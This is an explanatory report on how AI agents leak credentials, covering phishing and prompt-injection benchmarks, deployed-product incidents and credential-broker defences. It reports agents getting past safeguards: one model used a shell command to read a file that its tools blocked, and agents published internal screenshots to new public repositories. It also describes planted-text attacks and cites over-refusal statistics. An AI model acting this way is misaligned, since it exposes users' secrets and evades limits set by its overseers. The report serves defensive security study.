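| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.5% | 2.7% | 40.1% | 44.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.7% | 12.8% | 41.4% | 45.3% |

The directed leak rates understate the risk for an agent without added safety advice or tools, because three quarters of the runs included one or the other. In the runs with neither, the leak rate ranged from 31.2% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 86.5% for Qwen. In some scenarios, the password request was followed by a "verification" page that collected identity and financial details, and agents that had submitted a password tended to complete that page too.

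Claude Opus 4.8 had a lower leak rate when monitoring an inbox than when signing in on request (1.8% versus 31.2%), but it also had a much higher rate of false refusals (88.3% versus 6.6%). Its balanced accuracy was 55% when monitoring an inbox, close to the 50% expected by chance, compared with 81% when signing in on request.

That comparison makes Opus look a little worse than it should, because the false-refusal rate counts flagging a message without signing in as a failure, the same as ignoring it. Nobody had told the agent to sign in, and many users would be content if it reported a message about an unpaid bill and waited. In the main recovery tests, which also used an inbox, Opus flagged the matter in 722 of 768 cases and ignored it in the other 46.

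Without added guidance, GPT-5.6 Luna gave account data to 43.8% of the phishing pages in the inbox tests but submitted a form on only 12.5% of the genuine ones. Its balanced accuracy was about 34%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

### Warning signs in the address

Ahmed and colleagues disguised the phishing pages in eight ways, including a misspelled domain, the wrong domain ending (such as .net for .com), look-alike characters and a bare numeric address. In the directed tests, Claude Sonnet 5 never leaked credentials when the address contained look-alike characters or the browser showed a certificate warning. It leaked them in 34.4% of cases with the wrong domain ending, a difference that people also overlook.

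All seven models did worst or nearly worst on pages with the correct domain but an unencrypted connection (`http://` instead of `https://`). Their directed leak rates on these pages were between 81 and 94%.

Whether these cases belong in a test of deceptive recipients is debatable, because the password may well reach the real service. The danger is that someone on the network can read it or replace the page. The researchers count the case as a leak because their rules authorise only encrypted connections to the official domain. Excluding these pages would change the directed leak rate to about 10% for Sonnet 5 and 23% for Opus 4.8, so the finding that models leak would still hold.

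### Safeguards that improve both rates

In the directed setting, the researchers compared no guidance with three safeguards: general advice to act safely and use good judgement, a list of official domains with an instruction to check the page's domain against it before entering a password, and a tool that made this check for the model. Each cell gives the leak rate, then the false-refusal rate.

| Model | No guidance | General advice | Domain list and instruction | Checking tool |
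|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 31.2% / 25.5% | 23.4% / 24.0% | 12.5% / 1.0% | 12.5% / 4.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.9% / 18.8% | 53.6% / 7.8% | 12.0% / 0.0% | 12.5% / 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 64.1% / 0.0% | 59.4% / 0.0% | 25.0% / 0.5% | 14.1% / 0.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 71.9% / 25.0% | 70.3% / 21.9% | 22.4% / 1.6% | 18.8% / 1.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 83.3% / 14.1% | 75.5% / 14.1% | 20.3% / 7.8% | 20.3% / 1.6% |
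| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.9% / 5.2% | 88.5% / 6.8% | 71.9% / 15.6% | 62.5% / 23.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.5% / 3.1% | 85.9% / 3.1% | 54.7% / 0.0% | 39.1% / 4.7% |

General advice had little effect, and two models leaked more with it. The domain list and its instruction reduced leaks for every model and improved both rates for five of the seven. The checking tool improved both rates for four.

Most of the remaining leaks from the two Claude models probably occurred on unencrypted pages. These pages made up 12.5% of the phishing cases, which almost exactly matches the remaining leak rates. The instruction mentioned only the domain, which was correct on those pages. A rule that also required `https://` might therefore prevent most of the remaining leaks, though the researchers did not try one.

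The user's wording also mattered. GPT-5-mini's leak rate was 59.9% with a neutral request and 9.4% when the user asked it to vet the address first, but its false refusals rose from zero to 46.9%. Many of these refusals look sensible, because the user had told the agent to sign in only if the site checked out, and in half of the runs it had no official domain to compare with. The paper's breakdowns imply that at least seven in eight of GPT-5-mini's false refusals after a request to vet the address came from runs without an official domain. The domain list lowered the false-refusal rate largely because it let the agent make the check the user wanted.

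Urgent requests produced fewer leaks than neutral ones in six of the seven models, possibly because models have learned to associate urgency with fraud.

Safeguards were less dependable in the inbox. There the researchers also tried a policy that told the agent to release account data only on a service's official domain. GPT-5.6 Luna improved greatly, with leaks falling from 43.8 to 12.5% and false refusals from 87.5 to 40.6%. For Gemini 3.6 Flash, leaks fell from 16.7 to 6.2%, but false refusals rose from 31.2 to 87.5%. The policy was only text in the model's instructions, and no software enforced it. (A later section covers permission systems that do.)

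### Reaching the genuine site

An agent that recognizes a fake electricity bill message may still need to pay a real bill. In the recovery setting, a run succeeded if the agent ignored the phishing link, found the genuine site and submitted the right password there, without giving the attacker anything. The site's address was in either the account record or an earlier, genuine e-mail.

GPT-5-mini recovered more often than any other model, but in only 27.7% of the 672 cases where recovery was possible. It leaked credentials in another 10.4% and did neither in the rest. Opus 4.8 never leaked or recovered. GPT-5-mini recovered more often when the account record contained the full sign-in address (38.1%) than when it had to find the domain in an old e-mail (17.3%).

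Here too, part of the shortfall in recovery reflects how much a model does without asking. GPT-5-mini recovered in 54.2% of the runs with urgent wording and in none with cautious wording, and Ahmed and colleagues accept that a cautious request can be a good reason to wait. A model can also reach the genuine site and still leak credentials. Qwen did both in 35 runs, and in 12 of those it leaked them after it had already signed in to the genuine site.

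### From phishing to prompt injection

*CredLeakBench* tests fake pages but not hostile tools. None of its scenarios has a poisoned tool description or a hidden command, so its leak rates don't measure how often a malicious MCP server would get a password. The agents' browser was also simpler than the ones people use, and it had no password manager that declines to fill in a password on the wrong domain. The seven models do not include the strongest of late 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic announced on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

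A model that often leaks credentials to phishing pages can still resist most prompt injections. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives OpenAI's August figures for attacks that hide instructions in e-mails, web pages, files and tool responses. On average, 2.94% of these attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Luna, the model that leaked in half of the directed phishing runs. The tests are too different for an exact comparison, but a plausible reason for the gap is that developers train models to disregard commands from third parties, and a phishing page contains no command that conflicts with the user's request. A model's resistance to injection is therefore weak evidence that it will resist phishing.

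### AgentDojo and fixed attacks

Debenedetti and colleagues published AgentDojo, the earlier standard test for prompt injection, in 2024. It gives an agent ordinary tasks in simulated applications, such as banking, travel and Slack, and places hostile instructions in the data that the agent's tools return. Like *CredLeakBench*, it measures whether the agent resists them and whether it still completes the user's task.

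Current models rarely fail AgentDojo in its original form. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) ran it with a fixed attack goal on seven models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, and a single attempt succeeded in at most 2.2% of cases. The rate rose to 3.4–16.4% when the attacker instead aimed for a wrong result close to what the user had asked for, though such a result is not necessarily a theft. For harmful goals close to the user's task, the rate was 1.4–5.7%.

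The bigger weakness of a fixed test is that real attackers can revise their text after seeing how the agent responds, which is called an adaptive attack. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) describes adaptive attacks on twelve published defences that raised the success rate from nearly zero to over 90%. Those defences had seemed almost perfect because their developers had tested them on fixed attacks.

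A defence can also score well on AgentDojo by making the agent less useful. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates new attacks, tested a filter called PIGuard with the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The filter stopped all of AgentDojo's fixed attacks, which had succeeded less than 10% of the time without it. But the agent's success rate on ordinary tasks fell from 89.5% to 54.4%, and the newly generated attacks still succeeded 8.2% of the time.

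*AutoDojo* also found that vague requests are riskier. In the banking application, attacks on an older model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user's request left open what the agent should do, and 13.9% of the time when it specified everything. An instruction to pay someone else is easier to recognise as planted if the user has named the payee and the amount.

### Success rates and attack budgets

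An attack budget is the number of attempts an attacker gets. If every attempt had the same independent chance $p$ of success, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts would be

$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

An attack success rate means little without the number of attempts allowed. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) cites Anthropic's November 2025 figures for Claude Opus 4.5, which show that attacks in coding environments succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would be 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. The real figures are lower, presumably because attacks succeed quickly in some scenarios and keep failing in others. A developer therefore can't calculate the risk from many attempts using only the figure for one.

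How often attacks succeed also depends on the setting. VentureBeat reported in early 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface, attackers succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt. By the two-hundredth, the rate was 78.6% without Anthropic's extra safeguards and 57.1% with them.

Newer models have improved on such tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results on 1,810 attacks from public contests run by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them. The attacks covered coding, general tool use and computer use, with goals such as stealing data or moving money. In *BrowseSafe++* (2026), the attacker could instead adapt, with up to 64 attempts on each of 1,024 web tasks. The table lists these results alongside those from AgentDojo.

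| Model | Test | Attempts | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | AgentDojo, fixed goal | 3 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | AgentDojo, fixed goal | 3 | 2.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | AgentDojo, wrong result close to the user's task | 3 | 7.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | AgentDojo, wrong result close to the user's task | 3 | 32.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan's collected attacks | 15 | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan's collected attacks | 15 | 27.0% |
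| Claude Sonnet 5 | *BrowseSafe++*, adaptive | Up to 64 | 30.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | *BrowseSafe++*, adaptive | Up to 64 | 65.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | *BrowseSafe++*, adaptive | Up to 64 | 92.9% |

GPT-6 Astra's 8.5% is a large improvement on its predecessor, but it comes from attacks that people devised in early 2026, before Astra's release. An attacker who could adapt to Astra would probably succeed more often. OpenAI's internal test gives a lower figure, about 0.2% per attempt, but it uses GPT-Red, the company's automated attacker, and OpenAI also trained Astra with the GPT-Red approach.

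In *BrowseSafe++*, the original attacks succeeded on at most 4% of tasks with any of the seven models. After adaptation, the lowest success rate for any model was 30.7%, and 284 of the 1,024 tasks had a successful attack against every model.

Many of those successes only changed what the agent told the user. Attacks that required the agent to change something in an application succeeded 7.9% of the time against Claude Sonnet 5, compared with 40.6% for attacks that targeted its answer. For GPT-5.5, the rates were 28.5% and 81.4%. Stealing a credential through a tool call also requires the agent to act, so the lower rates are probably the better guide to that risk.

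## What exposures have occurred in deployed products?

Deployed agents have exposed real e-mails, passwords and customer records, but reports often mix three kinds of case. In an incident, someone takes data from real users. A vulnerability is a flaw through which a released product could leak data, and researchers usually demonstrate it on their own accounts before any victim is known. An accident is an exposure that nobody tried to cause. A case can change category. For example, an accident becomes an incident when a thief uses a password that an agent published.

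### Incidents with real victims

Postmark is a service that companies use to send e-mail from their software. In September 2025, the security company Koi found that an MCP server called postmark-mcp was sending its developer a hidden copy of every e-mail it handled. The copies could include password resets, invoices and internal memos. Koi called it the first malicious MCP server found in real use.

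The developer had copied Postmark's public code from GitHub and published it under the same name on npm, a registry of JavaScript packages. The first fifteen versions worked as advertised. Version 1.0.16 added the hidden recipient in one line of code. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates that version to 17 September, and OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025) confirms that it was the first malicious one.

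The server stole e-mails by adding an extra recipient after it received the model's call. The model had written only the usual recipient, subject and text, so a user who checked the arguments before approving them would have seen a normal message. ChatGPT now keeps a reviewed snapshot of tool descriptions, but that would not have helped either, because only the code changed.

The number of victims is uncertain. Koi assumed that a fifth of the 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, and so estimated that about 300 organisations were sending the developer between 3,000 and 15,000 e-mails a day. It called the result a guess. ThaiCERT puts total downloads before the package's removal at just over 1,643, which presumably includes the harmless versions, so the number of victims may be much lower.

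When Koi asked for an explanation, the developer deleted the package from npm without replying. Copies already installed kept working and still sent e-mail to the hidden recipient, so each user had to uninstall the server and replace any credentials sent by e-mail. According to Paubox, Postmark said that it had no connection with the package and that its own services were unaffected.

In the second incident, attackers stole prompts from inference providers, the companies that run models. Many applications reach models through OpenRouter, which passes each request to one of many providers. An agent's requests contain its whole context, including any keys pasted into it.

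*Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes how the security company Dragos put canary tokens into two million prompts. A canary token is a decoy credential that alerts its owner when someone tries to use it. Each prompt contained its own fake keys for Amazon's cloud service, so a single login attempt showed Dragos which prompt someone had read.

The decoys revealed that attackers had broken into at least three providers. Cornelißen (2026), in *Dragos*, reports that the earliest break-in dated back to mid-July and that none of the three providers knew until Dragos told them. According to *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), the attackers at one provider took every request that the researchers sent during several short periods, and someone tried some of the keys within hours. At the other two, the stolen requests included some marked for zero data retention, a setting that tells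 a provider not to keep prompts after processing them but doesn't stop an attacker from reading them as they arrive.

OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) announced on 22 November that OpenRouter had removed three providers and notified all customers who might be affected. OpenRouter also withdrew zero-retention status from 125 endpoints, the addresses at which providers offer particular models. The findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself. One provider, Together, has published a notice about leaked prompts from June and July 2026, so the thefts were not limited to decoys. But Dragos could track only its own fake keys, and the number of customers who lost working credentials is unknown.

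Dragos also found providers handling prompts in ways customers had not expected, without any break-in. MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, acknowledged that its security monitoring had copied web addresses from some requests into a log and automatically opened some of them, including addresses from zero-retention requests. It has switched this off for the affected routes and deleted the addresses, and it says it found no other disclosure of prompts or answers. But some addresses are themselves secrets, such as password-reset links and private links to documents. Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax's models, told users of three of those models to treat any confidential information they had sent as leaked.

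Thieves also search for agents' configuration files. In *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys*, the security researcher hrbrmstr (2026) describes an operator who stole 53 decoy credentials from a group of fake servers in six days. The operator's search list included files where Claude Code and Cursor keep their settings. Within ten seconds of each theft, someone tried the credentials on Amazon's service for running AI models. At that speed, an owner who discovers a real leak the next morning may be too late to prevent misuse.

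### Vulnerabilities in Claude Code

*Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) describes three flaws that researchers at the security company Check Point found in Claude Code. All three involved the shared configuration files in a project's folder. Anyone who can change the project can also change those files, and developers often download projects from strangers.

The first two flaws let a hostile project run commands on the developer's computer. With one, the commands ran without separate approval once the developer had agreed to open the project, and with the other, they ran before the developer could read the approval request. In both cases, the commands could access whatever the developer could, including any keys in local files.

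The third flaw exposed the developer's Anthropic API key. A project's settings could redirect Claude Code's requests to another server, and Claude Code began sending requests before the developer had agreed to trust the project. Claude Code included the key in a header of each request, so the other server received it even though the key was outside the model's context.

Besides running up a bill, a thief could use such a key to get at a team's files. Donenfeld and Vanunu showed that one stolen key was enough to read or delete files that colleagues had uploaded, because Anthropic lets a team's keys share a workspace. Yet ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerabilities in Claude Code Could Enable Remote Code Execution* lists this flaw's severity as 5.3 out of 10, compared with 8.7 for each of the other two.

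Anthropic fixed all three before Check Point published the details in February 2026:

| Flaw | Reported | Fixed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands ran without separate approval | 21 July 2025 | 26 August 2025 | A stronger warning when the project opens |
| MCP servers started before approval (CVE-2025-59536) | 3 September 2025 | 22 September 2025 | No server starts before the user approves |
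| API key left before approval (CVE-2026-21852) | 28 October 2025 | 28 December 2025 | No request leaves before the user trusts the project |

These changes give the developer a real chance to refuse, but a developer who agrees to trust a hostile project presumably remains exposed.

On 5 November 2026, OffSeq's *Caught in the Hook* still listed the second flaw as not known to be exploited.

### Planted text and vendors' responses

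Most other published vulnerabilities rely on text that an attacker plants where an agent will read it. Adversa AI's *Grok chat history leak* (August 2026) reported that when a user asked Grok, xAI's assistant, to summarise a web page, the page's author could obtain the user's chat history. The user did not have to click anything and saw no warning. Adversa, which sells security software for agents, had told xAI about the leak in June and could still reproduce it on 19 August.

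Adversa later got GitHub's Copilot CLI, a programming agent that runs in a terminal, to send out a type of file that projects use to store production passwords. Heaton (2026), in *Your AI coding agent can read everything you can*, reports that the contents reached the researchers' server in 28 seconds and that nothing on screen showed a file had been sent. The agent was in a mode that carries out steps without asking. One model leaked the file in half of the attempts, and two others refused. Copilot can choose the model automatically, so by default the user may not know which one is running.

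*AI Coding Assistants’ Built-In Browsers Open a Path to Developer Secrets* (Smith, 2026) reports related flaws in several companies' products, through which malicious pages could steal credentials. The affected products are Cursor, Copilot, Codex, VS Code and Claude Desktop.

Vendors disagree about whether they are responsible for fixing such leaks. The first four rows of this table come from reports Willison collected in 2025.

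| Product | What researchers could extract | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Private data that the assistant could read | Fixed |
| Salesforce Agentforce | Details of sales contacts | Fixed, with a new list of trusted addresses |
| Cursor, connected to Jira | An access token from the project's files | Called it a known issue and advised users to review their MCP servers |
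| Google Antigravity | Cloud credentials from the project's files | Listed such leaks as known issues that it was working to fix |
| Grok | Chat history | Not fixed by 19 August 2026 |
| GitHub Copilot CLI | A file of production secrets | Declined to treat it as a vulnerability |

Microsoft's and Salesforce's products both limited the addresses from which they would load images, but the limits had gaps. Salesforce's list still contained a domain whose registration had expired, so the researchers registered it and received the data there. Correcting the list stopped data from being sent to that domain, but it did not make the model any better at ignoring planted text.

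Cursor had no comparable mistake to correct, because the leak came from a chain of legitimate tools, as in the parasitic toolchain attacks described earlier. Cursor's advice to connect only to servers with trusted content is hard to follow when the connection is for handling customer tickets.

By default, Antigravity kept the agent from opening files that the project excluded from source control. This protection covered the agent's file-reading tools but not its command line. When those tools blocked access to a file, the model identified a shell command that could read it instead.

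### Accidents without an attacker

Claude Code asks before it runs an unfamiliar command, and the user can choose not to be asked about that command again. Anthropic documents that Claude Code saves this choice in a settings file in the project's folder. Lakera's *Your AI coding assistant just shipped your API keys* explains that the file stores the exact text of the command. If the command included a password, a developer who publishes the whole folder also publishes the password.

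In November 2026, the security company Apiiro reported how often this had happened on public GitHub. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) gives 1,122 secrets in these files and another 1,160 in older versions of projects, shared settings and saved chats. Smith (2026), in *The Convenience Click That Put 2,539 Secrets on Public GitHub*, gives 2,539 distinct secrets in 1,994 repositories, more than the sum of InfoQ's two figures. The reports agree on the cause and the rough scale, but a count of secrets doesn't show how many still work or whether anyone has used them.

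In this accident, a safety feature causes the leak, because answering an approval prompt creates a lasting copy of the call's arguments. Deleting one copy is not enough, so the developer has to revoke the secret, as with a pasted key.

In another accident, programming agents published more than 13,000 internal screenshots. The security company Glow found them in public GitHub repositories belonging to developers at more than 300 organisations (Heaton, 2026, *Nobody attacked. The AI agent published the screenshots itself*). The screenshots showed customers' billing records, an internal payments console and unreleased features.

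The developers had made a harmless request, usually for pictures of a page before and after a change. GitHub's command-line program could add text to a pull request but not images, which a person would have attached by dragging them into a browser window. The agents, which worked in a terminal, created a new public repository, put the pictures there and linked to them from the private pull request. When Glow reproduced the behaviour, the agent wrote in its reasoning that this was the only way to let reviewers see the images.

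The developer saw the pictures in the right place and had no reason to look further. Companies' own checks also missed them, because 93% of the repositories were under employees' personal usernames and software that searches for leaked secrets reads text, not screenshots. If the command-line program supported image uploads, agents would no longer need the workaround, but pictures already published would stay public until someone deleted them.

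The evidence is thinner for a case that Udinmwen (2026) reported in November in *'I leaked secrets'*. A coding assistant that could not find its configuration file during a routine code review read all the environment variables on the computer and exposed live passwords. It reportedly read entire configuration files over ten sessions. This behaviour fits the broad access and whole-file reading that earlier sections describe, but the report draws on the assistant's own account of its actions, and such accounts can be wrong.

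### Why the cases give no rate

Security companies and independent researchers discovered almost all of these exposures. The people affected usually had no sign that anything was wrong, because the e-mail still arrived, the summary still appeared or the pull request still had its pictures. Other leaks have therefore probably gone unnoticed, and the known cases reflect where researchers chose to look. Claude Code's settings file, for example, is easy to find because it has a distinctive name and public GitHub repositories are easy to search. A product with no published cases may be safer, or may keep its data where outsiders can't search.

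The companies that find leaks also tend to sell protection against them, which gives them a reason to publish the most alarming cases. Their findings can still be true. Anthropic fixed the flaws that Check Point reported, and OpenRouter acted on Dragos's results. But disclosures don't record the tool calls in which nothing went wrong, so nobody can calculate a leak rate from them.

Lakera came closest to measuring a rate by searching a defined set of npm packages for Claude Code's approval file. TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) reports that 428 of roughly 46,500 packages contained the file, and that 33 of the files, in 30 packages, held live credentials. That is about one in 13 of the published files and one in 1,550 of the packages. Neither figure measures the risk to a typical Claude Code user, because most users never publish an npm package,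 and many of the packages probably had nothing to do with Claude Code.

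## Can an agent use a credential it never sees?

People paste tokens into chats and commands because the agent needs access to a service such as GitHub. But GitHub only checks that the token is in the request when it arrives, so another program can add it after the model has written the tool call. The agent can then open the refund issue even though the token is neither in its context nor anywhere its commands can read.

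Hiding a token from the agent makes it much harder to steal, but does little to prevent a deceived agent from using the token in ways the user never wanted.

### The refund issue with a credential broker

A credential broker is a trusted component that adds a credential to an outgoing request outside the model's view. Some companies call it a vault. With a broker, the refund issue goes like this:

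1. Before the agent starts, the developer logs in to GitHub through the broker. The broker stores the token under a connection name, such as `github-billing`, together with the only address that may receive it, `api.github.com`.
2. The model writes a tool call that contains the connection's name and the issue's title and body.
3. The broker checks that this agent may use the connection and that the request is going to GitHub's address.
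4. The broker adds the token to the `Authorization` header and sends the request.
5. GitHub creates the issue, and the broker returns only the result, including the issue number, which enters the context.

A host that puts the token in a header does much the same job as a broker, but a host on the developer's laptop often keeps the token in a file or environment variable that the agent's commands can read. A broker keeps the token on the other side of a security boundary, for example in a separate container or on another machine.

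In an Anthropic example for Claude Code, a Git tool forwards the model's commands to a proxy outside the agent's boundary, and the proxy logs in to the repository.

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes an early, weaker design of the company's hosted service for long-running agents, in which the code Claude wrote ran in the same container as the credentials. An attacker could plant text that made Claude look through the container, then use the credentials it found to start new sessions without restrictions. The engineers considered narrowing what the credentials permitted, but that would have relied on an assumption about what Claude can't do with limited credentials, and Claude keeps getting more capable. Instead, they moved the credentials out of that code's reach. Claude's MCP calls now go through a proxy, which fetches the right credential from a vault and contacts the outside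 service.

*Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a similar change for agents in healthcare. An audit had found credentials in shell start-up files, `.env` files and configuration files that every account could read. The new design keeps all the keys in a helper container beside each agent, so the agent's own container holds none.

Such designs are not yet standard. According to *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), developers still handle agents' secrets ad hoc.

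### Hidden parameters

A framework can also pass the token to the tool's code through a parameter hidden from the model, as LangChain and OpenAI's Agents SDK do. On AWS, a developer can mark a function with `@requires_access_token` or `@requires_api_key`, and Amazon's software kit then fetches the credential and passes it to the function.

An example from Auth0 shows that keeping a credential from the model can take only a small change. In the faulty version, a tool for push notifications has a required `server_key` argument, and the system prompt contains the key so that the model can fill it in. The corrected version removes the argument and the key from the prompt, and the tool's code reads the key from an environment variable. The model still chooses the device and the message.

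Auth0 argues that secrets can safely be on the same machine as the agent, even within reach of the same process, as long as they stay out of the context. This is true of an agent that can only send notifications, but not of one that can run shell commands, because a single command can print the environment into the context. Anthropic's engineers had that problem with their shared container.

*Security boundaries in agentic architectures* (Ubl and Arora, 2026) therefore recommends running agent-written programs in a separate sandbox that has no access to the agent's secrets. Ubl and Arora work for Vercel, which sells such sandboxes, but their advice fits Anthropic's findings.

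A hidden value can also end up in storage. When an agent waits for a person's approval, the developer may save the state of the run and resume it later. This safety step can create an extra copy of the secret, as Claude Code's saved approvals can. OpenAI advises against keeping secrets in its hidden context object if the developer plans to store or transmit the saved state.

### Placeholders

Many command-line programs expect a key in an environment variable and cannot refer to a connection by name instead. Placeholder substitution lets them run unchanged. The variable contains a meaningless string, which the program puts into its request, and a proxy outside the sandbox replaces the string with the real key as the request leaves.

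Several companies now document this design. Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* describes it for Anthropic's hosted agents, and OpenAI's *Shell* describes a version called domain secrets. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes a sandbox that contains a fixed placeholder, such as `proxy-managed`. According to Earendil Works' *Secrets Handling*, the open-source sandbox Gondolin generates a random placeholder for each secret.

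The proxy needs a list of the hosts that may receive each key. If a program sends a placeholder to a host that isn't on the list, Gondolin blocks the request. Anthropic's proxy forwards the request with the placeholder unchanged, so the host receives a useless string. Both keep the key safe, but blocking also stops any other data in the request. Anthropic lets developers remove the host restriction but strongly recommends keeping it.

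The risk also depends on where in the request the proxy replaces placeholders. By default, Anthropic's proxy replaces them in both the headers and the body. Anthropic warns that the body is riskier because agents often assemble it from material they are working on. If the agent quoted its own settings in the refund issue, including the placeholder for the GitHub token, the proxy would insert the real token because GitHub is an approved host. Everyone with access to the repository could then read it. Restricting replacement to headers prevents this, and most services read keys from headers anyway.

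Vercel's proxy writes the authentication header and overwrites any header of the same name from the sandbox. Ubl and Arora point out that this also stops hostile code from substituting a different credential. Without this protection, an attacker could have the agent save the user's work to the attacker's account, the danger Trail of Bits described with the Figma server.

Placeholders don't work with every program. Some programs check a key's format when they start and may reject a placeholder. Others never send the key but use it to calculate a signature for each request, as Amazon's cloud service requires, and a signature calculated from a placeholder is invalid.

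Encryption adds work, because a proxy can't change a request it can't read. To handle encrypted requests to arbitrary services, the developer has to let the proxy decrypt the traffic, and also has to install a certificate so that the agent's programs trust the proxy. Some programs also ignore proxy settings. Anthropic gives the example of `fetch()` in Node.js, which ignores them by default. A purpose-built tool can make the authenticated request itself, which avoids the decryption, but someone has to write the tool.

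| | Hidden parameter | Broker with named connections | Placeholder |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model can read | Nothing about the token | The connection's name | The placeholder |
| Where the real token is | In the tool's code while it runs | In the broker | In the proxy |
| Whether the agent's shell commands can read it | Yes, if they can reach the place the tool gets it from | No, if the broker is outside the sandbox | No, if the proxy is outside the sandbox |
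| Main work for the developer | Changing each tool | Setting up a connection for each service | Certificates, proxy settings and incompatible programs |

Cloud companies use similar words for products that hide different kinds of credentials from agents. Google Cloud promises that an agent can never access a user's raw credential when Google's identity service is combined with two other Google products, which decrypt the credential only at a gateway. In other set-ups, the agent retrieves credentials from Google's credential manager. AWS promises in *Manage credential providers with AgentCore Identity* that agents never have direct access to long-term secrets or refresh tokens, but this still allows them to hold short-lived access tokens.

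Default settings can also undo much of the benefit. OpenClaw has a proxy that replaces secrets with placeholders, but it is off by default. Pluto Security tested Anthropic's hosted agents and found that vault secrets never entered the sandbox. It also found that changing the proxy settings from inside the sandbox could not bypass the network controls. But the default configuration switched on all eight tools, let them run without approval and allowed connections to any address.

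### Testing Corvic's vault

In September 2026, Kenney and colleagues ran two experiments on their employer's broker, Corvic Security Vault. Code that an agent runs there receives a list of connection names but no secret values. The vault adds each connection's credential to requests for that connection's own address.

One experiment used a connection to GitHub, and the other used one to FRED, the economic database of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. In each, the researchers decided beforehand what would count as a pass, then ran a fixed set of probes from Python code inside the sandbox. All 16 probes that they scored for security gave the expected result.

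| Area | Probes passed |
|---|---|
| The vault adds the credential only for the connection's own address | 5 of 5 |
| The running program's environment contains no credential | 2 of 2 |
| Files in the sandbox contain no credential | 2 of 2 |
| Other services receive no credential | 2 of 2 |
| The agent's code cannot observe the credential | 2 of 2 |
| The sandbox cannot obtain a cloud machine's own credentials | 2 of 2 |
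| A permitted call works | 1 of 1 |

The last row is the positive control. A sandbox with no network connection would never leak a token to another service, so the researchers also had to show that the token worked where it should. GitHub accepted a request and returned the account's identity, although the code had supplied no token. The researchers inspected a request that the code had prepared for GitHub and found no `Authorization` header, so the vault must have added one afterwards.

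The negative controls tested whether the token went anywhere else. Three public services that return whatever they receive returned no token. OpenAI's API replied that authentication was missing, even while the GitHub connection was active. The researchers also searched 20 environment variables and 12 places where programs usually store credentials, and found nothing. Requests timed out after six seconds when sent to the internal addresses that give credentials to machines in Amazon's and Google's clouds.

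The connection to FRED failed because FRED requires its key as a query parameter in the web address, but the connection's settings had the vault put it in a header. FRED returned a missing-key error and no data. Nothing leaked, but the connection was useless until someone corrected the settings. Kenney and colleagues scored security separately from whether a connection worked, so this failure does not count against the 16.

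The experiment never showed that the vault could use the FRED key, so the key's absence from other services proves little. Only the GitHub connection showed that the vault could use a credential while concealing it.

Kenney and colleagues call their study small and purposive, meaning they chose the cases deliberately rather than at random, and describe it as "a functional security evaluation, not a certification". They did not test what happens when a service redirects a request to another address, or when an attacker controls an approved destination. Their search could also have missed tokens in unfamiliar formats, and they did not verify how the vault encrypts what it stores or isolates customers from one another. The 16 passes out of 16 are therefore good evidence that the vault's basic mechanism works, but not that the vault is safe against attack.

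### Threats that a vault leaves open

Kenney and colleagues also rated eight threats with and without the vault. They scored likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplied the two, so the maximum score is 25.

| Threat | Without the vault | With the vault |
|---|---|---|
| User pastes a secret into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| Indirect prompt injection | 25 | 12 |
| Credential leaves for another service | 20 | 4 |
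| Code finds a credential in its environment | 20 | 4 |
| Connection has too many privileges | 20 | 15 |
| Thief reuses a long-lived token | 20 | 8 |
| Logs or error messages leak a secret | 16 | 8 |
| Connection has the wrong settings | 9 | 6 |

These scores are expert judgements that only rank threats, so a fall from 25 to 12 does not mean that attacks succeed half as often. The experts were rating their own company's product, and the experiments did not measure any of the scores. Kenney and colleagues write that the most valuable next step would be to run an established prompt injection test, such as AgentDojo, on an agent with a vault.

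The ranking is still informative because even the vendor rates two threats well above the rest. An over-privileged connection remains at 15 because hiding a token doesn't change what it permits on GitHub. Indirect prompt injection remains at 12 because an attacker can influence the agent's actions without stealing the token.

Kenney and colleagues write that wrong settings and prompt injection "move least", but their table contradicts this. The score for wrong settings falls by only three points, but the score for prompt injection falls by 13. Both scores stand out because they remain high.

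### Misuse of a hidden token

A broker would not stop the contractor in the confused deputy example. The agent's request for the private file names a valid connection and goes to GitHub's correct address, so the broker adds the token.

Checking the destination doesn't help much here. GitHub hosts both the company's private code and public repositories that anyone can read, so a rule that allows GitHub's address covers both. Anthropic cautions that the agent can send data to any domain on a proxy's approved list.

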